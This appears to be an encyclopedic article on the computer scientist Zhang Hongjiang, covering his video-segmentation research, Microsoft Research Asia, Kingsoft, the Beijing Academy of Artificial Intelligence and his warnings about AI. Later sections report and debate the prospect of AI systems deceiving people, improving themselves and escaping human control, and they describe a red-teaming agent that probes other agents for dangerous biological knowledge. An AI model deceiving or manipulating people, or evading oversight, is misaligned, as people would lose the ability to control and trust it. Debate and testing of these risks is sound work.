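# Zhang Hongjiang: Microsoft Research Asia, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and AI safety

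## Who is Zhang Hongjiang, and what did Zhang do at Microsoft in China?

Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江), born in 1960, is a Chinese computer scientist and executive who helped start Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, ran the software company Kingsoft and founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed non-profit research institute. Since 2023 he has publicly warned that advanced AI could threaten human survival, and he has signed joint statements on the danger with Chinese and Western scientists. He taught, hired or managed many of the people now in senior posts in Chinese technology, mostly at Microsoft.

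Hongjiang Zhang is easy to confuse with Ya-Qin Zhang (张亚勤), who is no relation. Ya-Qin Zhang, born in 1966, came to Beijing from the Sarnoff laboratory in New Jersey and was managing director of Microsoft Research Asia from 2000 to 2004, according to APNIC's speaker biography, *Ya-Qin Zhang*. He was Hongjiang Zhang's superior for much of Hongjiang Zhang's time at Microsoft. Ya-Qin Zhang later became president of the search company Baidu and co-convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings in which Hongjiang Zhang also took part.

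As a boy, Zhang went to a cadre school with his parents, and he was later among the first students to enter university after China restored its entrance examination, according to Wang Jingjing's (2016) feature *The Whampoa Academy of China's Internet* in the Chinese magazine *People*. He earned a degree in radio and electronics from Zhengzhou University in 1982 and a doctorate in electrical engineering from the Technical University of Denmark in 1991, according to the IT History Society. He worked at the Institute of Systems Science of the National University of Singapore, then as a research manager at Hewlett-Packard Labs in Palo Alto, California.

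### Finding the shots in a film

Zhang made his name in Singapore by working on how to search video. In the early 1990s, people could search a video archive only if someone had first watched the tapes and written down what was on them. Zhang wanted to give video something like a book's index and table of contents. The first step was to split a film automatically into shots, which are unbroken runs of frames from a single camera.

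An abrupt cut is easy to find because the picture changes completely from one frame to the next. Fades and dissolves are harder. In a dissolve, one shot dims while the next brightens on top of it, so the picture changes only a little at each step. Koprinska and Carrato explain in their survey *Temporal Video Segmentation* that a threshold low enough to detect a dissolve would also raise false alarms, because a moving camera or object may change the picture more from frame to frame than a dissolve does.

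Zhang, Kankanhalli and Smoliar presented the answer, which they called "twin-comparison", in *Automatic partitioning of full-motion video* (1993). The method needs a measure of how much two frames differ. One measure the group used was the colour histogram, which counts how many pixels fall into each of 64 colour classes. Adding up the differences between two frames' counts gives a single number. Because the histogram ignores where in the picture a colour appears, a person walking across an unchanging room hardly alters it.

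The program then works through the film with two thresholds:

1. If the difference between neighbouring frames exceeds the high threshold, the program records an abrupt cut.
2. If the difference exceeds only the low threshold, the program marks a possible start of a gradual transition.
3. From then on it also compares each new frame with that starting frame. This is the "accumulated" difference. It is a fresh comparison across a growing gap, not a sum of the small steps.
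4. When the difference between neighbours falls back below the low threshold, the program checks the accumulated difference. If that has passed the high threshold, a transition has taken place. If not, the program drops the candidate and moves on.

Zhang, Wu and Smoliar's later patent, *System for automatic video segmentation and key frame extraction for video sequences*, sets the high threshold from the film itself as μ + *a*σ, where μ is the average difference between neighbouring frames, σ is the standard deviation and *a* is an adjustable number above 2. The low threshold is 0.1 to 0.5 times the high one.

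In a made-up example, suppose that differences run from 0 to 100, with μ = 4, σ = 12 and *a* = 3. The high threshold is then 4 + 3 × 12 = 40, and the low threshold is a quarter of that, or 10.

| Neighbouring frames | Difference between them | Difference of the later frame from frame 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | | same shot |
| 2 and 3 | 72 | | abrupt cut |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | | same shot |
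| 4 and 5 | 2 | | same shot |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 14 | possible transition, starting at frame 5 |
| 6 and 7 | 16 | 29 | still open |
| 7 and 8 | 15 | 43 | still open |
| 8 and 9 | 13 | 55 | still open |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 56 | transition confirmed |

No step after frame 5 comes near 40, so a program with only the high threshold would have missed the dissolve. Now suppose someone waves a coat in front of the camera. The steps from frame 5 onward might be 14, 15, 12 and 3, much like a dissolve, but because the coat goes away again, the differences from frame 5 are 14, 18, 11 and 9. These are all below 40, so the program drops the candidate. If it had added up the steps instead, it would have reached 44 and wrongly reported a transition.

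A camera that pans across a landscape is a worse case, because the picture does end up different from where it began. The 1993 paper adds a separate analysis of motion to deal with this. Some dissolves pause for a moment, so the patent allows a few frames below the low threshold before the program stops tracking the transition. The average change between frames during the transition must also exceed that threshold. The inventors admit that a single pass is slow and depends heavily on well-chosen thresholds. To save time, they suggest a quick first pass over, say, every tenth frame, followed by a careful second pass only around possible transitions.

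Koprinska and Carrato report that Boreczky and Rowe found twin-comparison simple and very effective in a comparison on real video. The field has since moved to learned models. In *PERSIST* (2026), for example, a neural network gives every frame a boundary score between 0 and 1, though a threshold still turns the scores into a list of shots.

In the next steps of the same programme, Zhang and Alan Hanjalic devised a way to pick representative still frames and short previews by grouping similar frames and removing repetition (Hanjalic and Zhang, 1999, *An Integrated Scheme for Automated Video Abstraction*). The US National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2022 for his technical contributions and leadership in multimedia computing, according to *Hongjiang Zhang* (2025), a biography from SCAI, a Singapore government conference on AI. His election is firmer evidence of his scientific standing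 than the tallies in his official biographies, which for patents range from 62 in the US to "close to 200" worldwide.

### The laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft announced its Beijing laboratory, Microsoft Research China, in November 1998, with the speech-recognition scientist Kai-Fu Lee as managing director. Microsoft (1998) described the lab's purpose as long-term research on speech recognition and other ways to make computers simpler to use. Its researchers were to look five to ten years ahead and did not have to invent products. The company later renamed the lab Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA).

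By Wang's account, Ya-Qin Zhang came to Zhang Hongjiang's house in California to recruit him, and over wine the two talked about making "world-class multimedia things" in Beijing. Zhang Hongjiang wondered whether the laboratory was just a political gift from Bill Gates to the Chinese government, and whether China had students who could do research to the standard he wanted. When he visited in March 1999, a sandstorm darkened the sky during lunch, and he did not dare tell his wife about it. He still sold the house, and he told his parents that the family would be back in America in two years.

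By the end of 1999 Zhang headed the multimedia group, one of the laboratory's first. His colleague Harry Shum, who ran the graphics group, had read the new Chinese recruits' dissertations and told Zhang on his first day that they made him want to cry. The students were good, but nobody had taught them to write a paper. Zhang taught them, and he was not gentle about it. Wen Jirong, later dean of the School of Information at Renmin University, reported to him every week and told Wang that he used to go into the room afraid. When one student accepted all of Zhang's corrections to a draft without reading them, Zhang swore at him. The group had its first breakthrough in 2000, at the main academic conference on multimedia.

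Zhang also told Wang that everyone in China's face-recognition companies has some connection with him, because he was the first at the laboratory to work on face detection. That probably overstates his influence, but the laboratory did train many people. By 2016, more than 500 of its interns had gone into large Chinese technology companies and over a hundred taught at leading universities.

The extent of his responsibilities is less certain. The IT History Society credits him with leading the laboratory's work on multimedia, web search and data mining, natural language processing, and distributed computing. Reports from the time support the claim about multimedia. The other areas appear only in official-style biographies, as does the claim that his leadership was "critical" in making the laboratory world-class, which comes from *Hongjiang Zhang*, a profile by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications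 agency.

The best evidence for Zhang's title is *Maturing Fast* (2003), a feature Microsoft published while he held the post. It introduces him as "senior MSR Asia researcher and assistant managing director of the lab", and the official biographies agree. Some accounts call him "deputy" head, which is probably a loose translation. Wang at one point calls him "dean" of the laboratory, but this is a mistake, since Wang's own list of its first four heads is Lee, Ya-Qin Zhang, Shum and Hsiao-Wuen Hon. Zhang was not clearly second in command either, as Shum held that position in late 2002.

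By then, according to the same feature, Zhang's video research had led to work on Movie Maker, the home-video program in Windows XP. Microsoft's Movie Maker team could already use the laboratory's technology to split a long recording into shots, but it wanted software that would also choose the good ones. Zhang and his team studied amateur footage and noticed, for instance, that someone who pans and then holds the camera still has usually found something interesting. They combined such rules with a program that finds the beat in music, so that the best shots filled exactly the length of a song and changed in time with it. The product manager tried the result, AutoMovie, on forty minutes of a friend's holiday video and got five watchable minutes, mostly of the friend's child.

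In June 2004 *MIT Technology Review* put the laboratory on its cover as "The World's Hottest Computer Lab", a phrase that biographies of Zhang have repeated since. *From the editor in chief* (2004), the magazine's column on the cover story, lists more than $80 million of investment, 150 full-time researchers, some 200 interns and about 70 innovations that had reached products in five years. A summary of the issue by the blogger dabydeena (2004) adds 750 published papers and hundreds of patents. Most of these figures match those Microsoft had published seven months earlier for the laboratory's fifth anniversary, so they are likely the company's own. The comparison with other laboratories was the editor's. He had visited some three dozen corporate laboratories and had seen at least three foreign ones fail because they were minor players in their fields. He attributed the Beijing laboratory's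 success largely to the promotion of two former directors, Lee and Ya-Qin Zhang, to Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, and did not mention Hongjiang Zhang in the column.

### From research to products

Zhang's more distinctive work at Microsoft was the Advanced Technology Center (ATC), which he ran from its opening in November 2003. MIT Technology Review's *Getting from 'R' to 'D'* (2005) gives the fullest account of it. The laboratory had begun to produce more usable inventions than Microsoft's product groups could adopt. A research prototype needs a lot of testing and rewriting before millions of people can run it, and the product groups had their own deadlines. An invention might also arrive at the wrong point in a product's cycle. Zhang said that forming a team for it could be "too big a risk and too big a distraction".

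The laboratory had tried smaller remedies. At first it gave each of about a dozen projects two engineers to build demonstrations. In late 2001 it pooled the engineers in a Technology Transfer Group, which assigned them to whichever projects needed them. In November 2002 the laboratory's leaders, including both Zhangs and Shum, held a retreat at a hot spring in Zhuhai, near Macao, and left with a plan for something much larger. Ya-Qin Zhang had the idea and wrote the proposal. Gates agreed to a 50 percent increase in staff. Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, asked whether that was enough and removed the limit entirely, on the condition that the product groups pay for the work.

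Under that arrangement, the researchers produced a prototype, and the centre's engineers, who worked in the same building, refined and tested it until a product group could build it into a product. Dennis Adler, a manager in Redmond, kept each side informed of the other's schedules. Zhang thought the funding rule was especially clever, because a group that has paid for a project wants it to succeed.

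The centre opened with 20 people. Microsoft (2003) planned for 80 within a year, and by late 2004 it had about 100 people, 17 major projects and funding from six of the company's divisions. More than 30,000 people had sent in résumés, and Zhang held written examinations in 11 Chinese cities to sort them. The centre's first product, which went into Movie Maker 2.1, was software that shortens an hour of sports or news to five minutes of highlights. The centre also contributed automatic photo correction and cropping to the 2005 edition of Windows XP Media Center. Its biggest customer was Microsoft's mobile devices division, which Ya-Qin Zhang headed by then. In their book *Guanxi*, Robert Buderi and Gregory Huang found Shum and Zhang together in charge of nearly 500 people, in what felt like "a hungry start-up". Only biographies, such as the IEEE Computer Society's *Hong-Jiang Zhang*, describe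 the later range of work, from web services and games to servers and developer tools.

Microsoft usually designed products in the United States and adapted them for China afterwards. Zhang wanted the centre to offer more than efficiency, and he hoped to reverse that direction. "China is no longer just a follower," he told *MIT Technology Review*. He was more guarded with China Daily (2004), saying that a young laboratory in a developing country had "a need to prove ourselves". He put much of his effort into the new graduates, who had to learn to follow up with colleagues sixteen hours away and to say no to tasks they could not finish.

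Henry Chesbrough, a scholar of innovation at Berkeley, warned in 2005 that Chinese companies might hire such engineers away once Microsoft had trained them, and they did. At a staff meeting of the phone maker Xiaomi around 2013, Zhang asked who had come from the ATC, and 43 people raised their hands. Xiaomi's president, Lin Bin, had been the centre's director of engineering.

Zhang's second post was chief technology officer of Microsoft's research and development group in China. Some biographies call it the China group and others the Asia-Pacific group, most likely because the same organisation had different names at different times. Ya-Qin Zhang led the group, which grew to more than 3,000 engineers and scientists. Wang confirms Zhang Hongjiang's title, but the official biographies are the only record of what Zhang Hongjiang did in the role. They also say that Zhang Hongjiang sat on the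 committee that set Microsoft's strategy for Greater China.

By then he had begun to feel that the work mattered less. Microsoft's messaging program was losing to Tencent's QQ, and its search engine was losing to Baidu. A young engineer named Yang Yongzhi left to build a browser that did well abroad, and Zhang asked himself what Yang could have achieved by staying. He told Wang that his own work offered nothing new "aside from adding more profit to Microsoft". When Zhang Hongjiang resigned in 2011 to become chief executive of Kingsoft, Ya-Qin Zhang's first words were that he knew he could not keep him.

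## What did Zhang build at Kingsoft and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence?

Kingsoft was an odd destination for a Microsoft executive, because pirated copies of Microsoft Office had undercut its main product, WPS Office, for years. The company dates from 1988, and WPS was one of the first Chinese office programs. TechNode's *Software house Kingsoft seeks turnaround with USD 1bn cloud investment* (2014) explains that few people in China would pay for WPS when they could get the better-developed Microsoft version for nothing. Kingsoft also sold antivirus software, until its rival Qihoo 360 made its own free and Kingsoft had to do the same. The company relied on games, which brought in 68 percent of its 2011 revenue of RMB 1,020.5 million (about $160 million), according to Kingsoft's *Annual Report 2011*.

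Zhang became chief executive that October. Lei Jun, who had run Kingsoft until 2007 and now headed the phone maker Xiaomi, became chairman the same year, and Tencent became a shareholder. Revenue grew eightfold over the next five years. The figures below, in millions of RMB, come from Kingsoft's *Annual Report 2016*.

| Year | Games | Cheetah Mobile | Cloud, office software and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
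| 2012 | 851.4 | 386.3 | 173.5 | 1,411.2 |
| 2013 | 1,095.9 | 804.1 | 273.3 | 2,173.3 |
| 2014 | 1,252.8 | 1,768.7 | 328.7 | 3,350.1 |
| 2015 | 1,368.8 | 3,660.0 | 647.2 | 5,676.1 |
| 2016 | 2,545.7 | 4,448.6 | 1,287.9 | 8,282.1 |

Cheetah Mobile was the renamed antivirus business. It gave away security software, a browser and phone utilities, and made money from advertising. By the end of 2016 it had 623 million monthly mobile users, four-fifths of them outside China, and accounted for about 59 percent of the group's growth since 2012.

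The growth was expensive, and operating profit fell from 32 percent of revenue in 2011 to 12 percent in 2016. Kingsoft lost RMB 292.3 million in Zhang's last year. Its operating business was still profitable, and the loss came mainly from writing down its stakes in two listed companies, Xunlei and the data-centre operator 21Vianet, whose share prices had fallen. Zhang had sat on the boards of both, according to his ITU profile.

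### Kingsoft Cloud

Within months of Zhang's arrival, Kingsoft set up a cloud business to rent out storage and computing power over the internet. It already had two file-storage services that it could combine into one. It incorporated the subsidiary, Kingsoft Cloud, in the Cayman Islands in January 2012. Xiaomi invested that November, according to Kingsoft's *Annual Report 2012*, and made Kingsoft's storage the default on its phones. By late 2014, about 68 million Xiaomi users kept photos, videos and other files there.

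In December 2014 Kingsoft announced that it would put more than $1 billion into the cloud over three to five years. It also paid $172 million for 11.6 percent of 21Vianet, a stake it later wrote down. Cloud revenue rose from RMB 11.5 million in 2013 to RMB 737.2 million in 2016, according to Kingsoft's 2017 annual report. The 2016 figure was still only 9 percent of the group's revenue. Kingsoft Cloud listed on Nasdaq in May 2020, more than three years after Zhang had left, and raised $586.5 million before expenses.

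Zhang's biographies, such as the Singapore Conference on AI's *Dr Hong Jiang Zhang*, call him the founder of Kingsoft Cloud. The title is reasonable, since he was chief executive of both Kingsoft and Kingsoft Cloud, but he shares the credit. Kingsoft Cloud's *History, Development and Corporate Structure* describes the company as Kingsoft's creation and praises the leadership of Wang Yulin, who joined in December 2012 and later became its chief executive. According to Xiaomi, Lei persuaded the board to spend the billion dollars.

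Zhang retired from Kingsoft on 1 December 2016, when his term ran out. The company told the Hong Kong stock exchange in *Retirement of Dr. HongJiang Zhang as Executive Director and Chief Executive Officer* (2016) that he had no disagreement with the board and would stay on as a consultant.

He next headed the Technical Strategy Research Center at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He also became a venture partner at the investment firm Source Code Capital and a senior adviser to the Carlyle Group, an American private-equity company. By April 2025 he was chief adviser to the One North Foundation in Singapore and had a role at the AI company WIZ.AI. SCAI's 2025 biography lists him as WIZ.AI's co-founder and chairman in its heading but as an adviser in its text. Zhang has kept working in the AI business while warning about AI.

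### An institute with government backing

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology-transfer convention in Beijing. China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the city's mayor, Chen Jining, attended, according to Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (2018). The Beijing Municipal Government says BAAI was launched by the city's science commission and Haidian District, where many of Beijing's universities and technology companies are. It was therefore a government project from the start, although Zhang is often called its founder.

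Beijing and the national Ministry of Science and Technology fund BAAI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 review of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, links BAAI to the government's Zhiyuan Plan. The plan called for a laboratory that would study basic ethical questions and also promote "indigenous innovation" (technology that China develops for itself), and BAAI has had both tasks ever since.

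Chinese officials call BAAI a "new type" of research institution. It doesn't have to teach students, as a university does, or eventually help a company make money, as a corporate laboratory does. Much of its early work was funding other people's research. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that BAAI brought together Peking University, Tsinghua University and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Meituan. Its BAAI Scholars programme, which planned to choose 100 people in 2019, supported everyone from established chief scientists to young researchers. The institute also set up joint laboratories with universities and companies. In a speech also carried by Huanqiu, BAAI's first director, Huang Tiejun, said the institute supported talented people while protecting the interests of the organisations already in the field. This probably meant that professors could take BAAI's money without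 leaving their universities.

That arrangement makes BAAI's output hard to measure. The city government says BAAI "assisted" in more than 1,470 papers in its first three years, along with 44 patents. Many of those papers presumably came from scholars who would have published anyway.

Zhang and Huang had different jobs. The chairman of an institute like this usually heads the council that oversees it, approves its plans and chooses its director, while the director runs the research. English sources translate the director's Chinese title as "dean", "president" or "director". Huang, a computer scientist at Peking University, presented the scholars programme, reported on progress and launched the models. Zhang brought experience of running large laboratories and knew many people in technology in China and abroad. It would be wrong to credit him personally with BAAI's technical work.

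### Principles and models

The institute's first widely noticed publication was the Beijing AI Principles, a statement on ethics released in May 2019 with Peking University, Tsinghua University and an industry group that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who headed BAAI's centre for AI ethics and safety, spoke for the principles in public. Zhang's contribution is less clear.

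Most of the document concerns the general benefit of "humankind and nature", but it also calls for continuous efforts to make AI systems more controllable and to research the risks of superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. It appeared more than three years before ChatGPT, when few official or industry documents anywhere mentioned such risks. The principles were voluntary and had no means of enforcement.

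BAAI then became one of the first organisations in China to build large language models, and its WuDao series became famous for its size. WuDao 2.0, released in June 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. This comparison overstates WuDao's advantage, because WuDao used only some of its parameters for any given input while GPT-3 used all of them. Accounts of the size record differ. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) attributes it to WuDao 1.0 and dates that model to 2020, while Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) gives 2021, which fits the release of WuDao 2.0.

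By the time it released WuDao 3.0, in June 2023, BAAI had stopped competing on size. The new Aquila language models, which worked in Chinese and English, had 7 billion or 33 billion parameters. BAAI also released a version for writing code and a set of models for images and video. Anyone could download the models and, in Aquila's case, use them commercially. Huang argued that no single company or institution should monopolise large models. China Policy was sceptical of BAAI's claim that Aquila met China's data rules, because BAAI had not released the training data and the model had learned partly from ordinary internet sources such as Wikipedia.

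Alongside the models, the academy released FlagEval, a platform for testing them. At launch, it had 84,433 questions in 22 sets and scored models on accuracy, efficiency and robustness.

### The June 2023 conference

People in the field call BAAI's annual conference the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after China's most-watched television show. The 2023 meeting opened on 9 June in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, with speeches by a vice-minister of science and a deputy mayor. More than 200 researchers and practitioners took part, some of them online, including people from Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic. Ya-Qin Zhang also attended. The meeting focused particularly on AI risk and had a separate forum on safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

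Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened that forum by video on 10 June. "The stakes for global cooperation have never been higher," he said, according to Caixin's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). He wanted countries to agree on international standards through an inclusive process and to find ways to verify that others were developing powerful systems safely. He admitted this would be difficult. As a start, he suggested that scientists share more of what they learned about safety, as far as intellectual property allowed. He also described "scalable oversight", which means using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. In the discussion afterwards, he praised China's expertise and said he hoped Chinese and American researchers would work on safety together.

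Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who had recently left Google, gave the closing talk. Much of it was technical. Hinton had been studying "mortal computation", in which a network's knowledge depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware. This would save a great deal of energy, but the knowledge would be lost if the machine broke. An ordinary program can run on any suitable computer, so what it has learned survives.

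He then warned that he expected superintelligence much sooner than he used to, and he worried most that such systems would become very good at deceiving people. A system with that skill would not need a body, because it could talk people into acting for it. He saw one small advantage for humanity in the fact that people build these machines, so the machines may lack the aggressive goals that evolution gave humans. But he knew of no case in which something much less intelligent controlled something much more intelligent. He told the young researchers in the audience that he hoped they would find a solution.

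Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said that AI could greatly improve life everywhere or destroy civilisation, and he asked governments to regulate it. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, talked about studying how AI systems work internally. Researchers can measure every neuron in an artificial network and change any connection, while neuroscientists can record only a few of the brain's cells at a time and have to respect the patient. Tegmark hoped this work would eventually produce systems that people could prove trustworthy. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist known for his work on verification, was less hopeful about checking what AI systems will do, because many of them work in ways nobody can explain.

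Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with the alarm and said AI was "nowhere near" human-level intelligence. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which no machine could do. He expected future systems to pursue goals that their designers set, so designers could make sure the systems had no wish to dominate anyone.

LeCun and Hinton therefore disagreed about both timing and control. LeCun's argument about control assumes that designers can write down the goal they really want. Huang and six co-authors had addressed that problem in a 2021 paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile, which could either make them happy or stimulate their facial muscles. LeCun's argument depends on ruling out the second option, and he did not explain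 in Beijing how to do that.

### Safety work and the builders' dilemma

BAAI held another safety forum at its 2024 conference, and Zhang spoke at these forums. BAAI also helped host an international dialogue on AI safety in Beijing in March 2024. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* judges hosting such events to be BAAI's most important contribution to safety.

Its own research on the subject is thinner. FlagEval's "safety and values" category checks, for instance, whether a model will help with cyberattacks or other crimes, whether it reveals private information, and whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP". As of late 2024 it had no test of whether a model could copy itself to other computers or otherwise escape human control, although this is the danger BAAI's leaders talk about most gravely.

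Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, concludes that BAAI "has not been a major producer" of safety research. It also criticizes Huang's 2021 paper, which discusses real problems but uses the word "consciousness" for several different things and proposes remedies that the paper itself calls extremely difficult.

BAAI both builds powerful models and promotes safety, and Huang's actions in 2023 show the tension between these aims. He signed an open letter that asked for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, and that June he launched WuDao 3.0. The launch didn't break the letter's terms, because its Aquila model was far less powerful than GPT-4. He later said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, and that society should invest as much in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it. BAAI's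 publications suggest that it has not divided its own effort equally between the two.

### BAAI after Zhang

No exact date is available for the end of Zhang's chairmanship. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* still calls him chairman and Huang dean in late 2024. Logogram's essay, from mid-2025 or later, calls Huang chairman and former president. These descriptions suggest that Huang took over between the two dates, but he may have done so earlier, since foreign descriptions of Chinese institutions are often out of date. The Singapore Conference on AI's undated biography calls Zhang chairman of BAAI in one line and chairman of its Academic Advisory Committee in another. Most likely, he was BAAI's founding chairman, handed that post to Huang and stayed on as an academic adviser.

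Wang Zhongyuan is now the director. At the conference in June 2026, he presented four AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision (Zheng, 2026, *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*, in a Chinese financial newspaper). One helps doctors read heart scans. Another, AREX, assists with a research project from the reading to the writing of the paper, and a third acts as a personal assistant.

The fourth bears directly on safety. It simulates an attacker trying to obtain a harmful protein and looks for points where other AI agents would reveal dangerous knowledge or help design the protein. Developers can then fix those weaknesses before a real attacker finds them. This is more concrete than most of BAAI's earlier safety work, though it deals with misuse by people and does not test whether an AI system would escape control.

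Most of BAAI's effort now goes into models of the physical world. While a language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, BAAI's Physis-v0.1, also new in June 2026, is designed to predict the next physical state, such as what happens to a cup that slides off a table. It converts video, depth measurements and signals from touch sensors into a single internal representation, which it uses to make its predictions. In an interview in the same newspaper, Wang Zhongyuan stressed that this was only version 0.1. He said that good data about the physical world was very scarce and that he expected this kind of model to need at least three to five more years of development.

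BAAI may have to do that work with less American technology. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly added the institute to its Entity List, so companies need a licence to send it goods or software covered by American export rules. Scientists can still meet under the listing, but it makes BAAI a more awkward partner for the Americans its conferences were meant to attract.

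## Why does Zhang think advanced AI is dangerous, and how well do the arguments hold?

Zhang expects AI systems to become more capable than people and then start improving themselves. He fears that people could then lose control of them, even if nobody intended harm. He set out this reasoning most fully in a speech in Beijing in March 2024, but did not explain why a more capable system would become dangerous. He partly explained this in an interview in Singapore in September 2026.

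### The Beijing speech

Zhang spoke on 24 March 2024 at the China Development Forum, an annual conference run by a research centre of China's State Council. Most of the speech was enthusiastic, according to Liu (2024), in *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会*, a summary for the organisers. Zhang described a robot that was able to pick the extinct animal out of a pile of toys: it passed over the tiger and the lion and took the dinosaur. He ranked large models with agriculture, industry and information technology as the fourth great technological revolution. Then he told this official audience that artificial general intelligence might lead to human extinction. His argument had four steps:

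1. Models become more capable as they grow, and they become general instead of being good at one thing.
2. Digital systems can learn from one another and pass on what they know, which people do slowly and badly.
3. Machines' ability to learn therefore rises exponentially while people's hardly rises at all, so machines overtake people.
4. A system that can improve itself then creates risks that people may be unable to control.

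The first step has held up well, although Zhang defended it badly. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), a translation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, records a panel discussion he joined in Beijing around the same time. The moderator, Zhou Zhonghe, mentioned Yann LeCun's view that training on text alone would not produce human-level intelligence. Zhang replied that people who expected this route to hit its limits soon were "not real practitioners", a description that does not fit LeCun, who is a prominent AI researcher.

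Zhang was no more careful about Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Zhou suspected that it was only imitating the physical world. Zhang quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he could not understand what he could not create, and concluded that a system able to create a scene must understand it. This doesn't follow, because Feynman said that creating something was necessary for understanding it, not that it was sufficient.

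Some Chinese researchers also rejected the emphasis on size. In an interview summarised in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025), Song-Chun Zhu wanted China to explore several routes at once, including models of human cognition and learning from "small data". But by 2026 Zhang could point to a general model that had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad without special training. Such results support his forecast more than his explanation of it, because better training methods, as well as size, contributed to them.

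The second step is the strongest. Zhang took it from Geoffrey Hinton, who had closed BAAI's 2023 conference with a talk on the same subject. If a thousand copies of one network are each trained on a different book, each copy adjusts its internal numbers, and the operators can average the adjustments so that every copy gains from all thousand books. People can share what they learned from a book only by telling others about it.

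Averaging works only between copies of the same network, but developers can also train one model on another's answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026 American security agencies accused Chinese companies of using it on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless but added that many AI companies use distillation. Both governments therefore accept that the method works.

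The third step is much looser, because Zhang did not say what his two lines measure. Skills at chess, driving and running a company have no common unit, and machines improve at them at very different speeds. His best evidence was chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov expected machines to help human players. They did for a while, but today's chess programs need no human help. Zhang thought the same would happen in most jobs, and that machines would also take over any new work they created.

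Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, though. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, who was also on the panel, thought AI would master any task people could define and score, but did not expect it to match human creativity, emotion or free will within ten or twenty years. Zhang agreed about creativity and free will, but thought a machine might learn emotion as a "reward function", the score an AI system tries to raise during training.

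The argument has a gap at the fourth step, because a system can be far better than people at everything and still do what they want, as LeCun had argued at BAAI's 2023 conference. Zhang told the forum that self-improvement was more frightening than unemployment, but did not explain why it would lead to a loss of control.

Sceptics in China have gone further. CSIS's translation of *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么*, an article on what China and the United States could discuss about AI, includes the objection that extinction by a super-AI has "a certain color of science fiction and romanticism". The article adds that AI has not yet shown destructive power comparable to that of nuclear weapons. That is true, but it is weak evidence about systems that nobody has built yet.

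Hinton, whose argument Zhang borrowed, told Zhao (2025) that the safest course might be to design superintelligent systems to care about people as a mother cares for her baby. If he is right, the outcome depends on such a system's goals, which Zhang's two lines do not describe.

### The cost figures

Zhang also announced a "new Moore's law", named after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He said that models advance by a generation every one or two years, that the cost of training falls to a quarter every 18 months, and that the cost of running a model falls to a tenth every four months.

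At the claimed rates, training costs would fall about 2.5-fold a year (fourfold every 18 months) and running costs 1,000-fold a year (tenfold every four months). In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year.

| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Fall per year | Time to fall to a tenth |
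|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, training | Training a model | 2.5-fold | 30 months |
| Zhang, running | Using a model | 1,000-fold | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Reaching a fixed score on a test | 13-fold | 11 months |

These are different measures, because a developer pays for training once per model, while running the model costs money every time someone asks a question. Epoch AI's estimate is closer to the running cost, but it holds the quality of the answers constant. It therefore includes savings from cheaper chips and from small models that can now do what only large ones could before, as well as the extra expense when a model needs a long chain of reasoning to get the answer right. Zhang did not say what level of quality he had in mind.

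Even so, the difference is too large for definitions to explain. At Zhang's rate, a task that cost a dollar to run in March 2024 would have cost about three millionths of a cent in September 2026, compared with about a sixth of a cent at Epoch AI's rate. In Epoch AI's example of a steep fall, the cost per question on a PhD-level science test dropped from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is more than 80-fold a year, still far below Zhang's 1,000-fold. Zhang may have mistaken the effects of a brief price war for a lasting trend.

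The mistake barely weakens his argument about extinction, because a system could escape control whether it was cheap or expensive. Cost matters more for misuse because it affects how many people can afford a dangerous model, and a 13-fold drop each year is fast enough to worry about.

### Will general models replace specialised ones?

Zhang's longest argument on the panel was with Li, about business. Li thought that Chinese companies could do well by applying AI, as they had done with the mobile internet, and that many practical jobs did not need a model as large as GPT-4. Zhang thought "this time may be really different". He said that each time OpenAI added a feature, some companies went bankrupt because a general model now did what their only product did. He compared large models to Microsoft's operating system in the 1990s, which other software companies had feared in the same way. He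 said a company whose specialised model scored 70 points would always have to fear a general model that scored 90.

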